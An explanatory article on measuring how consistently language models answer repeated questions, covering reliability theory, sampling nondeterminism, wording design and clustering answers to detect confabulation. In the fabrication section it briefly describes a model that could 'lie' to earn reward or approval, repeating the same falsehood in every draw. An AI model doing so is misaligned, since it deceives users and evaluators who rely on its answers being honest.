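# Test-retest reliability and generalizability theory applied to language model answers

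## What reliability theory says about repeated answers

Test-retest reliability is the agreement between results when the same subject takes the same test again. Psychologists developed it because people's scores changed from one sitting to the next. They later built generalizability theory, which splits the variation in scores among its sources. Both apply to large language models because a model may give different answers to the same question. Researchers repeat questions to learn how dependable a model's output is as a measurement and to catch answers that the model has made up.

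Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that, when asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?", sometimes gives this correct answer and sometimes names a different mutant, G12D, even though the instructions are identical. In an invented example, asking ten times produces G12C seven times and G12D three times. Even without knowing any pharmacology, a reader can tell that at least three of the ten answers are wrong if the drug has one target. Why they are wrong is much less clear. The model may have learned the fact only weakly in training, it may be guessing between two labels that appear in similar texts, or the phrasing of the question may be affecting its answer.

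*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes an open-source model that was asked three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), then 15 June, then 1 January. All three were wrong. Because the answers disagree, someone who didn't know the real date could still tell that at least two were wrong. If the model had answered 15 June every time, the answers would have given that person no evidence of an error.

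### Where the differences come from

A language model builds its answer out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large language model psychometrics* that at each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text produced so far. The software then picks one token. Picking at random, in proportion to the probabilities, is called sampling. The software adds the chosen token to the text before the next step, so one early pick can largely determine the rest of the answer. For example, once a "D" follows "G12", the rest of the answer will most likely describe a G12D drug.

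Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software picks a token. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the token "C" has probability 0.7 and "D" has 0.3 at temperature 1, these become 0.84 and 0.16 at temperature 0.5, and 0.60 and 0.40 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token always wins, which is called greedy decoding. The same model would then give G12C ten times out of ten even though the underlying probabilities are still 0.7 and 0.3, so ten matching answers at temperature zero are little more informative than one.

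The random picks come from a pseudo-random number generator, and the random seed is the number that starts it. With the same seed, prompt, model and settings, the answer should be the same, but in practice it may not be. Ye and colleagues treat greedy decoding as deterministic, but *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies in which outputs varied between repeated requests even under greedy decoding, including on hosted services that users expected to be deterministic. One cause is batching. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) notes that vLLM, a program for running models, does not reproduce seeded sampling exactly when it handles requests in batches. (Computers round as they add, so grouping the same sums differently can shift a probability slightly and change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.) Fixing the seed is good practice, but it mostly hides the variation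 by showing the same sample again.

A draw is one answer sampled from a model in response to a fixed prompt in a fresh context. The context is the text available to the model when it answers. A wording is one of several ways to phrase the same question. The Sotorasib example consists of ten draws under one wording.

### The true score

Classical test theory, the oldest account of inconsistent scores, treats an observed score as the sum of a true score and an error. Borsboom (2005), in *True scores*, traces it to a paper that the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth read in 1888. Astronomers already had a theory of errors for their observations. They measured a planet's position many times and averaged the scattered readings. Edgeworth proposed treating the marking of student essays the same way. He took the average judgement of competent critics as the true judgement, and each critic's departure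 from it as an error.

Taking a test can affect how a person answers it the next time. Someone who takes a test twice in one afternoon remembers the first set of answers, gets tired, or learns something from the questions. After a year the memory has faded, but the person may have changed. Neither retest repeats the first measurement the way a second telescope observation of a planet does.

*Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968), by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, gave reliability theory its standard form. To treat repeated answers as independent, it uses a thought experiment that the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld published in 1959. *Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) reprints the passage from pages 29 and 30 of the book. An interviewer asks a Mr. Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, washes his brains, and asks him again,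 repeating this many times. Mr. Brown isn't sure what he thinks, so he sometimes answers favourably and sometimes not. His true score is the probability that he will answer favourably, which is estimated by the proportion of favourable answers. The brainwashing makes the answers independent of one another, and without it an average over imaginary repetitions would have no clear meaning.

Nobody can erase Mr. Brown's memory between askings, but giving a model the same prompt in a fresh context comes close. The text it works from contains no trace of the earlier askings, and its parameters, the numbers set in training, have not changed. Researchers already work this way to keep runs independent. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) describes eight runs of one prompt on one scientific paper, each in a new context window for this reason. *The Two-Process Theory of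 Machine Self-Report* (2026), a questionnaire study, reports 22,140 calls to 41 models at temperature 1.0, with each item in its own context. The study used sampling rather than greedy decoding partly because measures of reliability mean little without it.

Language models don't always meet the assumption that the same respondent answers each time with no memory of earlier answers. Some chat services keep notes on a user from one conversation to the next, and a provider may replace the model without announcing it. A replacement becomes more likely as the interval between askings grows. Ten draws within an hour mostly reflect the randomness of sampling, while a retest after eight months, such as the one in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, can also pick up changes in the service. Still, with a fixed model and clean contexts, repeated answers are about as independent as rolls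 of dice, which has never been close to possible in human testing.

If G12C scores 1, any other answer scores 0, and the seven-in-ten share would hold over an endless run of draws, then the true score in the equation is 0.7. Each correct answer has an error of +0.3 and each wrong one an error of −0.7, so the errors over the ten draws sum to zero: 7 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = 0. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, lists the zero average of the errors among the unstated assumptions of nearly all widely used benchmarks. In Lord and Novick's version, the errors average zero by definition, because the true score is the average of the observed scores, so there is no assumption to test. Borsboom opens a chapter on the subject with a remark by Philip Levy from 1969: "Nothing, not even real data, can contradict classical test theory".

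The "true" score of 0.7 is the model's average score on this prompt at this temperature. Sotorasib's target is G12C, so a score based on the facts alone would be 1. A model that had learned the wrong label in training and repeated it in every draw would have a true score of 0 and no measurement error.

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Classical test theory defines it as the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. Suppose a model answers four questions once each, and its long-run shares of correct answers are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. These shares are the true scores, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.145. The variance from draw to draw is zero for the first and last questions and 0.21 for the middle two, which averages 0.105. The observed variance is therefore 0.145 + 0.105 = 0.25, and the reliability is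 0.145 / 0.25 = 0.58. Differences between the questions account for 58% of the variance in single answers, and chance accounts for the rest.

If the model's share were 0.7 on each of four new questions, the true scores would have zero variance and the reliability would be zero, even though each question would behave just as the Sotorasib question did. Reliability in this sense is a property of a set of things that somebody wants to tell apart, so it makes no sense to quote it for a single question. For a single question, the useful notion is stability, which is how much a model's answers agree in meaning over draws and wordings (instability is how much they differ).

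### Which differences count as error

Classical test theory puts everything that makes two scores differ into a single error term, which is crude even for test scores. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) illustrates the problem with a study of twenty adults who had survived a disaster. Two interviewers each talked to every survivor, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The estimated variance was 1.84 for differences between survivors, 1.82 for the interviewers' disagreement over which survivors were more anxious, and only 0.27 for the same kind of disagreement between raters. An investigator with only a single estimate of error might well have hired more raters, which would not have reduced the error from the interviewers.

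*The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, 1972) sets out the alternative, generalizability theory. It treats a score as one of many that would have served the same purpose. Another examiner could have given the test, on another day, with other questions, and the person using the score would have accepted the result just as readily. That person wants the average over all these acceptable observations, which the book calls the universe score and uses in place of the true score. Reliability then becomes a question of how accurately one can generalize from the observations at hand to the whole universe of acceptable ones, hence the theory's name.

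A generalizability analysis starts by identifying the object of measurement and the facets. The object of measurement is whatever the investigator wants the scores to tell apart. In psychology this is usually a person, but Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, points out that it need not be. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the examiner or the day. When one model is questioned repeatedly, the questions are the objects of measurement, and wordings and draws are the facets. An investigator looking for made-up answers wants to know which questions the model handles badly, so the questions, not the model, correspond to the people taking a school examination. If the purpose is instead to rank ten models, the models are the objects and the questions become a facet, because another set of questions would have done as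 well.

Some evidence suggests that questions are the right thing to tell apart. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* describes eight runs in which a model answered the same 44 questions about one paper, and it reports how similar the answers were for every pair of runs, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Average similarity varied little between pairs of runs, from 0.631 to 0.700, but it varied a lot between questions. Similarity was 0.921 for the question asking for the publication reference, against 0.664 over all questions. A check on individual questions needs this pattern, though the evidence comes from one model and one paper, and text similarity is only a rough measure of agreement in meaning.

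Deciding which conditions count as interchangeable is harder, and it can't be settled by calculation. In the teaching module *Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (1992) imagines an investigator who wants to measure writing ability and will accept any college instructor with a doctorate in English as a rater. Another investigator might want high school teachers. Both choices are reasonable, but a result from the first study may be of little use to the second investigator. The same problem arises with the wording of questions. "What does Sotorasib target?" is a fair substitute for the original question, but "Which KRAS mutant does Sotorasib target?" is doubtful because it names the protein. It is a different question for an investigator who wants to know whether the model can name the drug's target unaided, though it may be acceptable to one who only cares about the mutation. *How many prompts,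 models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) makes a similar distinction for models that grade essays and other texts, treating a paraphrase that adds a criterion to the grading instruction as a different instrument.

A model's score and its reliability both depend on which conditions are allowed to vary. Suppose that the original wording of a question gives G12C in 70 percent of draws and two acceptable rewordings give it in every draw. If only draws may vary, the model's score on the question is 0.7. If wording may vary too, and the three wordings are equally good and make up the whole universe, the score is 0.9. Kishore shows the effect on reliability with simulated ratings of 120 pieces of student writing. Repeated runs of a single prompt on a single model agreed at about 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. For a user who would have accepted other prompts and models too, a single rating from the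 same data had a coefficient of only 0.74. Researchers more often report the first kind of figure, which measures only consistency across repeated runs.

In classical test theory, repeated draws correspond to test-retest reliability, and repeated wordings correspond to parallel forms, which are two versions of a test meant to be equivalent. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) applies both terms to language models and describes a case where repeated draws alone would not have been enough. GPT models had seemed to show human-like preferences in moral dilemmas, but many of those preferences reversed when Oh and Demberg (2025) changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". A thousand draws with the original labels would have given a very precise estimate of the preferences without revealing that many of them depended on the labels.

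### Reliability, validity and fabrication

Validity is whether a measurement captures what the investigator intends it to capture. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but always wrong. Language models can also be consistently wrong. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports five runs of each model and prompt on a set of project management exam questions, where overall accuracy varied by at most 1.6 percentage points from run to run. The paper warns against reading this consistency as correctness, since a model can misread the same restrictive phrase in the same way each time.

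Stanford AIMS Lab also makes a stronger claim, that a procedure which gives a different result at every application cannot be measuring anything about the model. This is reasonable for a leaderboard score but goes too far for the birthday question. The three dates are useless as dates, but we can learn something about the model from how widely they scatter. If a second batch of draws scattered as widely as the first, the amount of scatter would be a reliable measurement, even though no single answer was. In classical test theory, the scatter is a nuisance to average away. Anyone looking for made-up answers wants to keep it, and then has to ask whether it is a valid measure, meaning whether wide scatter indicates that the model lacks the information.

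Whether repeated draws expose a made-up answer depends on what "made up" means. Fabrication here means specific false content that a model produces without having the information asked for, such as the invented birthdays. Farquhar and colleagues prefer the word "confabulation", which they define as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, in that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats the two words as synonyms in short question answering, but the difference affects what repeated draws can show. Confabulations are unstable to some degree by definition, so repeated draws are bound to expose them if there are enough draws. Whether fabrications are unstable is an empirical question about how models behave. A model with no record of somebody's birthday might still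 answer 1 January in every draw.

A learned falsehood instead comes from an error in the training data, such as a common misconception, which the model reproduces. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish these cases from confabulations because the model is consistently wrong. They also set aside systematic failures of reasoning, and cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward (the quotation marks are theirs). To lie, in the ordinary sense, is to have the right information and state something else. A model trained to produce whatever earns approval could do the equivalent, and do it the same way in every draw. From the ten answers alone, it would be indistinguishable from a model that had learned a falsehood, or from one that knew the answer and gave it.

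## Setting up the repeated questioning

To measure a model's stability, an investigator chooses the questions, fixes the model version and settings, writes the wordings, asks each wording several times in fresh contexts, and keeps the raw answers. Most of the effort goes into holding everything constant except the one condition under study. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes repeated runs, reworded prompts, and changes of settings or model version. They lead to different designs:

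| Design | What changes | What stays fixed | What disagreement reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest | The draw | Prompt, version, settings | Sampling and rounding in the computation |
| Parallel forms | The wording | Version, settings | Sensitivity to phrasing |
| Drift | The date or model version | Prompts, settings | A change in the model or the service |

Parallel forms and drift studies both need retest data as a baseline. Suppose a model answers G12C in 70% of draws and G12D in the rest under each of two wordings. The wording makes no difference, but one draw from each wording will still disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Someone who asked each wording once could easily mistake this sampling variation for an effect of the wording, so every wording needs several draws (a later section covers how many).

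A single repeat is too weak a baseline for detecting drift. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) ran a small open model, Qwen3 4B, three times on 3,380 test questions, restarting the software each time and changing nothing else. Between any two runs, 25 to 62 answers switched between right and wrong. When the two most similar runs served as the baseline, an automatic check flagged the third as a changed system. Rane therefore recommends at least three baseline runs. Real drift also occurs, and Lin cites substantial shifts in GPT-4's performance between its March and June 2023 versions.

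### Choosing the questions

Questions should come from the area where people intend to rely on the model, since stable answers about capital cities are little evidence that answers about obscure drugs will be stable. Each should have one definite answer, because people and models may answer an ambiguous question differently for reasons other than ignorance. Facts that change, such as who holds an office, are a bad choice for a drift study.

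Questions that have no answer also help check for fabrication. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models pairs of mechanics problems, each made up of a valid problem and a twin with a changed value or assumption that made it impossible. A model that solves the valid problem and rejects the twin is doing more than answering whatever it gets. The factual equivalent would be to ask for the target of a real drug and then the target of an invented one.

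The investigator also has to check the answer key. Yang and Wang cite an audit that revised almost half the items in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. If the key is wrong, a correct answer that the model repeats in every draw is scored as an error each time.

### Fixing the model and its settings

Lin recommends using a provider's programming interface (API) rather than its chat website. The API lets the investigator name an exact version and control the settings, while the website may add memory or custom instructions to the prompt. Investigators who run a model on their own hardware should also record which software runs it. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, cites a comparison of five such programs using the same weights and prompts, in which one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by 16.6 percentage points.

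The output limit is easy to overlook. Verma found that Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on school mathematics with a limit of eight tokens, which cut off every answer, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Cut-off answers can also be mistaken for unstable ones, so it is worth raising the limit until almost no answers reach it.

The right temperature depends on the purpose. To learn what users will experience, use the temperature they get. Temperature 1 is better for studying the model's own probabilities, because it leaves them as the model computed them. (A related setting, top-p, discards the least likely tokens before sampling and so cuts off rare answers.)

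Pinhanez and colleagues measured how much the choice matters. They asked models multiple-choice questions ten times each and called a question consistent if at least nine of the ten answers matched. In the published version, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, report that small models typically answered 50% to 85% of questions consistently. The earlier preprint, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, gives these shares for a general-knowledge test:

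| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |

A stability figure for a small model is therefore almost meaningless without the temperature, though temperature matters much less for the two larger models. All of these models date from 2024 and had to give the letter of their answer without reasoning first.

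Many newer models write out reasoning before they answer, and some let the user set how much. With little reasoning, the answers mostly reflect what the model can recall immediately. With more, the model can also compare candidate answers, detect a contradiction or conclude that it lacks the answer. An investigator can use either setting but shouldn't pool answers from both.

Reasoning can also cause technical failures. *Fidelity Is Not Enough (2026)* tested models on extracting values from technical datasheets. One Qwen model got the same verdict in every repeat on only 13 of 25 items. The software had trouble with the model's reasoning mode, and some runs ended without submitting anything. With reasoning switched off, the model passed 25, 24 and 24 of the 25 items in three runs.

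Web search changes what is being measured even more. If ten draws all find the same web page, they will probably agree, whether or not the model had the fact stored in its parameters. That is fine for testing a search product but useless for finding out what the model has stored. Yang and Wang turned off tools and web search wherever the software allowed it. An investigator should also check the logs, because models use the tools available to them. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* reports that, before its setup was restricted, GPT-5.1 called an extra tool before submitting its extraction in every case, and Claude did so in 80% of cases.

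### Why temperature zero is not enough

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee that a model will give the same answer each time. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested five models at temperature zero with a fixed seed. It ran eight multiple-choice tasks ten times each and counted the questions on which all ten runs agreed. With a few solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option every time on 99.6% of puzzles about the order of three objects, but on only 50% of college mathematics questions. Mixtral-8x7B did so on 7% of the mathematics questions. Neither model produced the same full text in all ten runs for any mathematics question.

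The batching and rounding mentioned earlier cause this because the order in which numbers are added can change the rounded total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01. A graphics processor (GPU) adds long lists of numbers in an order that can depend on how many requests it is handling together.

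*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues (*Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, September 2025), attributes differing answers to identical requests mainly to changes in batch size as server load varies (quoted in Willison, 2025). Other people's traffic can therefore alter the answer to a request. Atil and colleagues had already seen a hint of this when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own processors without the usual speed optimisations and got identical results every time.

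When rounding decides between two nearly tied tokens, the rest of the answer can change too. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to a model one at a time and then again under simulated traffic. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens but diverged quickly after the first difference. Rane tested a school mathematics problem with and without a speed feature that in theory leaves the output unchanged. With the feature on, the text matched the original for 46% of its length and then gained one extra word. The original gave the correct answer, 26, and the new text gave 13.

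Such differences have more chances to occur when a model reasons at length. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using a common 16-bit number format, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in its accuracy on a competition mathematics test across these set-ups. The variation on that test disappeared when the model used 32-bit numbers.

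Work on deterministic inference in 2025 largely solved the problem for people who run their own models. He and colleagues rewrote the kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Gond and colleagues note that vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, have adopted the method. In Rane's tests with ordinary kernels, a restart changed the text of 24.56% of answers and switched 1.38% between right and wrong. With the new kernels, every answer was identical after restarts and after Rane shuffled the order of requests, but the model ran about 4% slower.

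The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server. Gond and colleagues measured a 56% drop in SGLang's throughput when just one of eleven simultaneous requests required determinism. A later method, *CoRun (2026)*, achieves 15% to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant kernels while keeping the tokens deterministic. Users of a hosted service still depend on the provider to enable such a method.

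Exact repetition still doesn't measure the model's instability, because greedy decoding gives G12C every time whether that answer's probability is 0.51 or 0.99. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests with one deterministic answer per prompt underestimate how often models fail, including how often they produce rare but dangerous outputs.

Joshi and colleagues go too far in concluding that deterministic inference is itself harmful. Their evidence mostly concerns single runs at temperature zero, and the new kernels don't require temperature zero. An investigator can sample at temperature 1 with ten different recorded seeds and get ten separate draws, each exactly reproducible. Where the hardware allows it, this is the best arrangement for a retest.

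The variation that remains at temperature zero can't replace sampling either. In Rane's data, 70% of the switches between right and wrong associated with speed features occurred in the 10% of questions where the top tokens were closest, so repeated runs at temperature zero would seldom show a 70/30 split between answers.

### Writing the wordings

Two wordings are interchangeable if an expert would give the same answer to both, at the same level of detail and with the same information to go on. Here are four candidates for the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?":

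| Candidate | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Sotorasib acts on one molecular target. Name it." | Keep | New sentence structure, same information |
| "What's the target of Sotorasib?" | Adds little | Almost the same string of tokens |
| "Which protein does Sotorasib bind to?" | Reject | "KRAS" is a complete answer, so G12C and G12D no longer conflict |
| "Does Sotorasib target KRAS G12C or G12D?" | Reject | Supplies the answer, so the model only has to recognise it |

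The third candidate is especially misleading because a model that wavers between the two mutants could answer "KRAS" in every draw and look stable.

Rewording a question can also change its meaning in less obvious ways. Lin describes a test in which GPT-4 had to judge whether a character knew something. It failed when asked "Did they know?" but succeeded when asked whether they more likely knew or didn't. The second wording asks for a best guess, while GPT-4 apparently required more certainty to answer the first. A disagreement between the two answers would therefore be evidence about how much certainty the model required, not about whether it understood the story.

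The answer options are part of the wording too. Yang and Wang first let models mark a problem "solved" or "cannot solve". They later retested four models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve", and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones. A change like this makes a different test, so the answer format should stay the same across wordings unless the investigator wants to study the format.

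The opposite mistake is to use paraphrases so similar that they amount to extra draws. The answers to five versions that differ by a contraction or a comma may agree almost perfectly, but that would be very little evidence of how the model handles the ways real people ask. Lin suggests varying the punctuation, the labels and order of any options, and whether the prompt is a question or a statement. For open questions, sentence structure and vocabulary matter at least as much.

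High agreement across wordings can also come from the wordings themselves. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash (2026)* compares repeats of one prompt with reformulations that changed how the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5's answers to 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu were more alike across reformulations (0.962 on a similarity scale) than across repeats (0.932). It would be odd for rewording alone to make a model more consistent, so perhaps the reformulations guided the answers towards a common structure. Gemini 3 Flash showed no real difference (0.966 and 0.968).

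It is best to write the wordings before seeing any answers and to have a second person who knows the subject check them. After that, they should all stay in, because dropping a wording that produced strange answers would remove the sensitivity the test is meant to measure. If a wording turns out to be faulty, the investigator should report it and explain why it was removed. Lin asks researchers to disclose abandoned variants in any case.

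### Asking, and keeping the answers

Each draw needs its own context, containing the same instructions and one question. A second answer in the same conversation is not an independent retest, because the model computes it from text that includes the first answer. The model may repeat "G12D" because that answer is already in the context, or it may switch because people often repeat a question when they are unhappy with the answer.

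*Who Flips? (2026)* examines a stronger version of this, in which a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly and is then given an argument for a wrong option. Some models abandon the correct answer. This measures resistance to pressure, and a model whose answers are very stable over fresh draws could still change them when challenged.

Several practical details can spoil the independence of draws:

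- Memory and custom instructions must be off.
- Each draw should use a different seed, or none.
- Some software stores answers and returns the old one when it receives an identical prompt. Lin suggests disabling this or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. Disabling it is cleaner, since an identifier changes the prompt slightly.
- The wordings should go out in mixed order. If all the draws for one wording run in the morning and all those for another run at night, a change in the service could pass for an effect of phrasing.

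Lin recommends storing the full prompts, the complete answers before any processing, the times and the token counts. Verma shows why the complete answers matter. Three automatic methods of extracting the final number from the same stored mathematics answers gave accuracies from 54.59% to 90.37%. If only the extracted numbers had been stored, nobody could have told the model's errors from extraction errors. The complete answers also show whether a response was cut off, blank or a refusal, each of which a script may record as a wrong answer.

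### How much answers vary in practice

Overall accuracy hides most of the variation in individual answers. In the preprint by Pinhanez and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-instruct's accuracy at temperature 1 had a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points over ten runs, yet the model answered just half the questions consistently. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* also reports small ranges in exam scores, as low as 0.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash, but these totals don't show how many individual answers changed.

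Total scores on short tests also vary between runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models with 20 seeds each on mathematics tests, two of which had only 30 and 40 problems. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds. The 15 is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because with 30 independently answered problems the standard deviation can't exceed about 9 points (the square root of 0.25/30). Even 5 points is large enough to reverse many comparisons between models. Several published improvements disappeared when the team repeated the tests, and they recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small.

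Newer models often answer much more consistently on narrow tasks, though this varies by model. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations (2026)*, models answered two survey questions ten times on behalf of each of 340 respondents. The reliability of a single answer was 0.97 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other.

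Answers are less stable on tasks that involve many steps or judgements. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability (2026)*, AI agents analysed the same simulated financial data three times and decided whether returns were predictable. When returns were not predictable, all three verdicts matched in 85% of cases for the model Sol, 80% for Opus and 70% for Terra. Themes drawn from customer feedback varied still more. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* scores the change in themes between runs, where 0 means identical sets, and reports 0.616 for Claude Fable 5, 0.706 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.877 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of that variation may come from runs dividing up and naming the same complaints differently, which is much harder to judge than whether two answers are both G12C.

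## Deciding whether answers agree and scoring their stability

To score stability, the investigator sorts the stored answers into semantic clusters, which are groups of answers that mean the same thing, and then computes a score from the cluster sizes. Splitting one meaning across two clusters by mistake makes the model look less stable than it is, while merging two meanings hides a real disagreement and makes the model look more stable than it is.

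### Judging whether two answers mean the same

Exact matching takes the least computation. Software removes differences that don't matter and compares what is left. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) sets a separate rule for each type of answer. Numbers lose their units and thousands separators, and match if they differ by less than about one part in a million. Short texts lose capitals, punctuation and articles. Exact matching works for option letters and for the final numbers of school mathematics problems. It fails on free text, where "KRAS G12C" and "the G12C mutant of KRAS" count as different answers. It can also count different answers as the same, because 5 mg and 5 g both become 5 when the units are removed. Questions about doses need a rule that converts units instead of removing them.

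Farquhar and colleagues use two-way entailment, which can match answers that are worded differently. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is true, and two answers belong in the same cluster if each entails the other. The software takes the answers in order, adding each to an existing cluster if it fits and starting a new one if it doesn't. The entailment judgments can come from a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small model that labels pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral, or from a general language model given the question and both answers.

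A third method compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that related texts have similar lists. Two answers count as the same if their embeddings are close enough. This can wrongly match answers that share a subject but differ in meaning. For example, the embeddings of "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" and "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" will probably be close, because the sentences share a subject and nearly all their words. A stricter threshold may separate them, but it will also start to count paraphrases as different answers.

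McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared these methods with a person's sorting. GPT-4o-mini gave 100 answers to each of 131 questions with several correct answers, such as naming a piece by Beethoven, and a human annotator grouped the answers by meaning. The table shows the share of answer pairs on which each method agreed with the annotator:

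| Method | Questions where the answers had several meanings | Questions where all answers meant the same |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, NLI model | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Two-way entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, well-chosen threshold | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings, loose threshold | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The last column is the share of pairs that each method correctly joined. A perfectly stable question would therefore appear to have about 89% agreement between draws under the NLI model and 80% under GPT-4o-mini. Embeddings with a good threshold do almost as well as GPT-4o-mini, but finding that threshold requires answers that someone has already sorted. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and a current one may well judge better.

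A stronger model can also group all the answers in one call. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a prompt that contains the question and every answer, and the model assigns each answer a cluster number. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore hedging, so "I guess Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital city of France" go in the same cluster. For ten answers, one call replaces up to 90 entailment checks (45 pairs, each checked in both directions).

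A model that groups answers may choose its own level of detail. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, acknowledges that several groupings can be valid depending on the level of abstraction, but its prompt leaves the level ambiguous. Under that prompt, the model should group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, and separate answers that recommend different drugs or drug classes. Ibuprofen and naproxen are different drugs of the same class, so both instructions apply to them. A safer prompt gives a rule for the specific question, for example that two answers agree only if they name the same mutant.

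Models used as judges can also be unstable. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) reports a test in which three models picked the best of five responses to a set of questions, 100 times each, with only the random seed changing. Agreement among the three ranged from 0.167 to 1.00 across the repetitions, with a median of 0.433. Choosing the best response is much harder than deciding whether two short answers match, so these figures probably overstate the problem for clustering. It is still worth sorting a hundred or so pairs by hand, including near misses such as G12C and G12D, and running the judge over them several times before using it on the rest.

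It makes sense to count refusals separately and compute stability over the remaining answers, because a model that answers "I don't know" in every draw is perfectly stable and has fabricated nothing.

### Answers at different levels of detail

A model asked when something happened may answer "the 1920s" in one draw and "the early 20th century" in another. The first entails the second but not the reverse, so two-way entailment puts them in separate clusters even though both may be true. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar case. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1998" in one draw and "1 October 1998" in others. The entailment test split these answers, and the resulting score wrongly marked the model's answer as a confabulation.

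The split is a mistake if the investigator needs only the year, but not if they need the exact date, because "1998" is then incomplete. The simplest remedy is to specify the level of detail in the question ("In which year did BSkyB launch its digital service?").

That isn't always possible, and answers are often nested, meaning that one implies another but not the reverse. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, found at least one such pair among the sampled answers for 64% of the questions in one trivia set and 93% in a set based on Wikipedia, averaged over eight models. An NLI model labelled the pairs, so these figures include its mistakes. Its labels also sometimes depended on the order of the answers. When it labelled one answer as contradicting another, it gave the same label with the order reversed in 92.8% of cases.

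Matching any two compatible answers creates a different problem. Chejarla's rule for dates treats a missing month or day as a wildcard, so "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which contradict each other. Clustering assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out. When this assumption fails, the clusters can depend on the order of the answers. If "2000" comes first, both full dates join it in one cluster. If the full dates come first, they form two clusters and "2000" joins one of them. Counting matching pairs avoids this problem because two of the three pairs match in any order.

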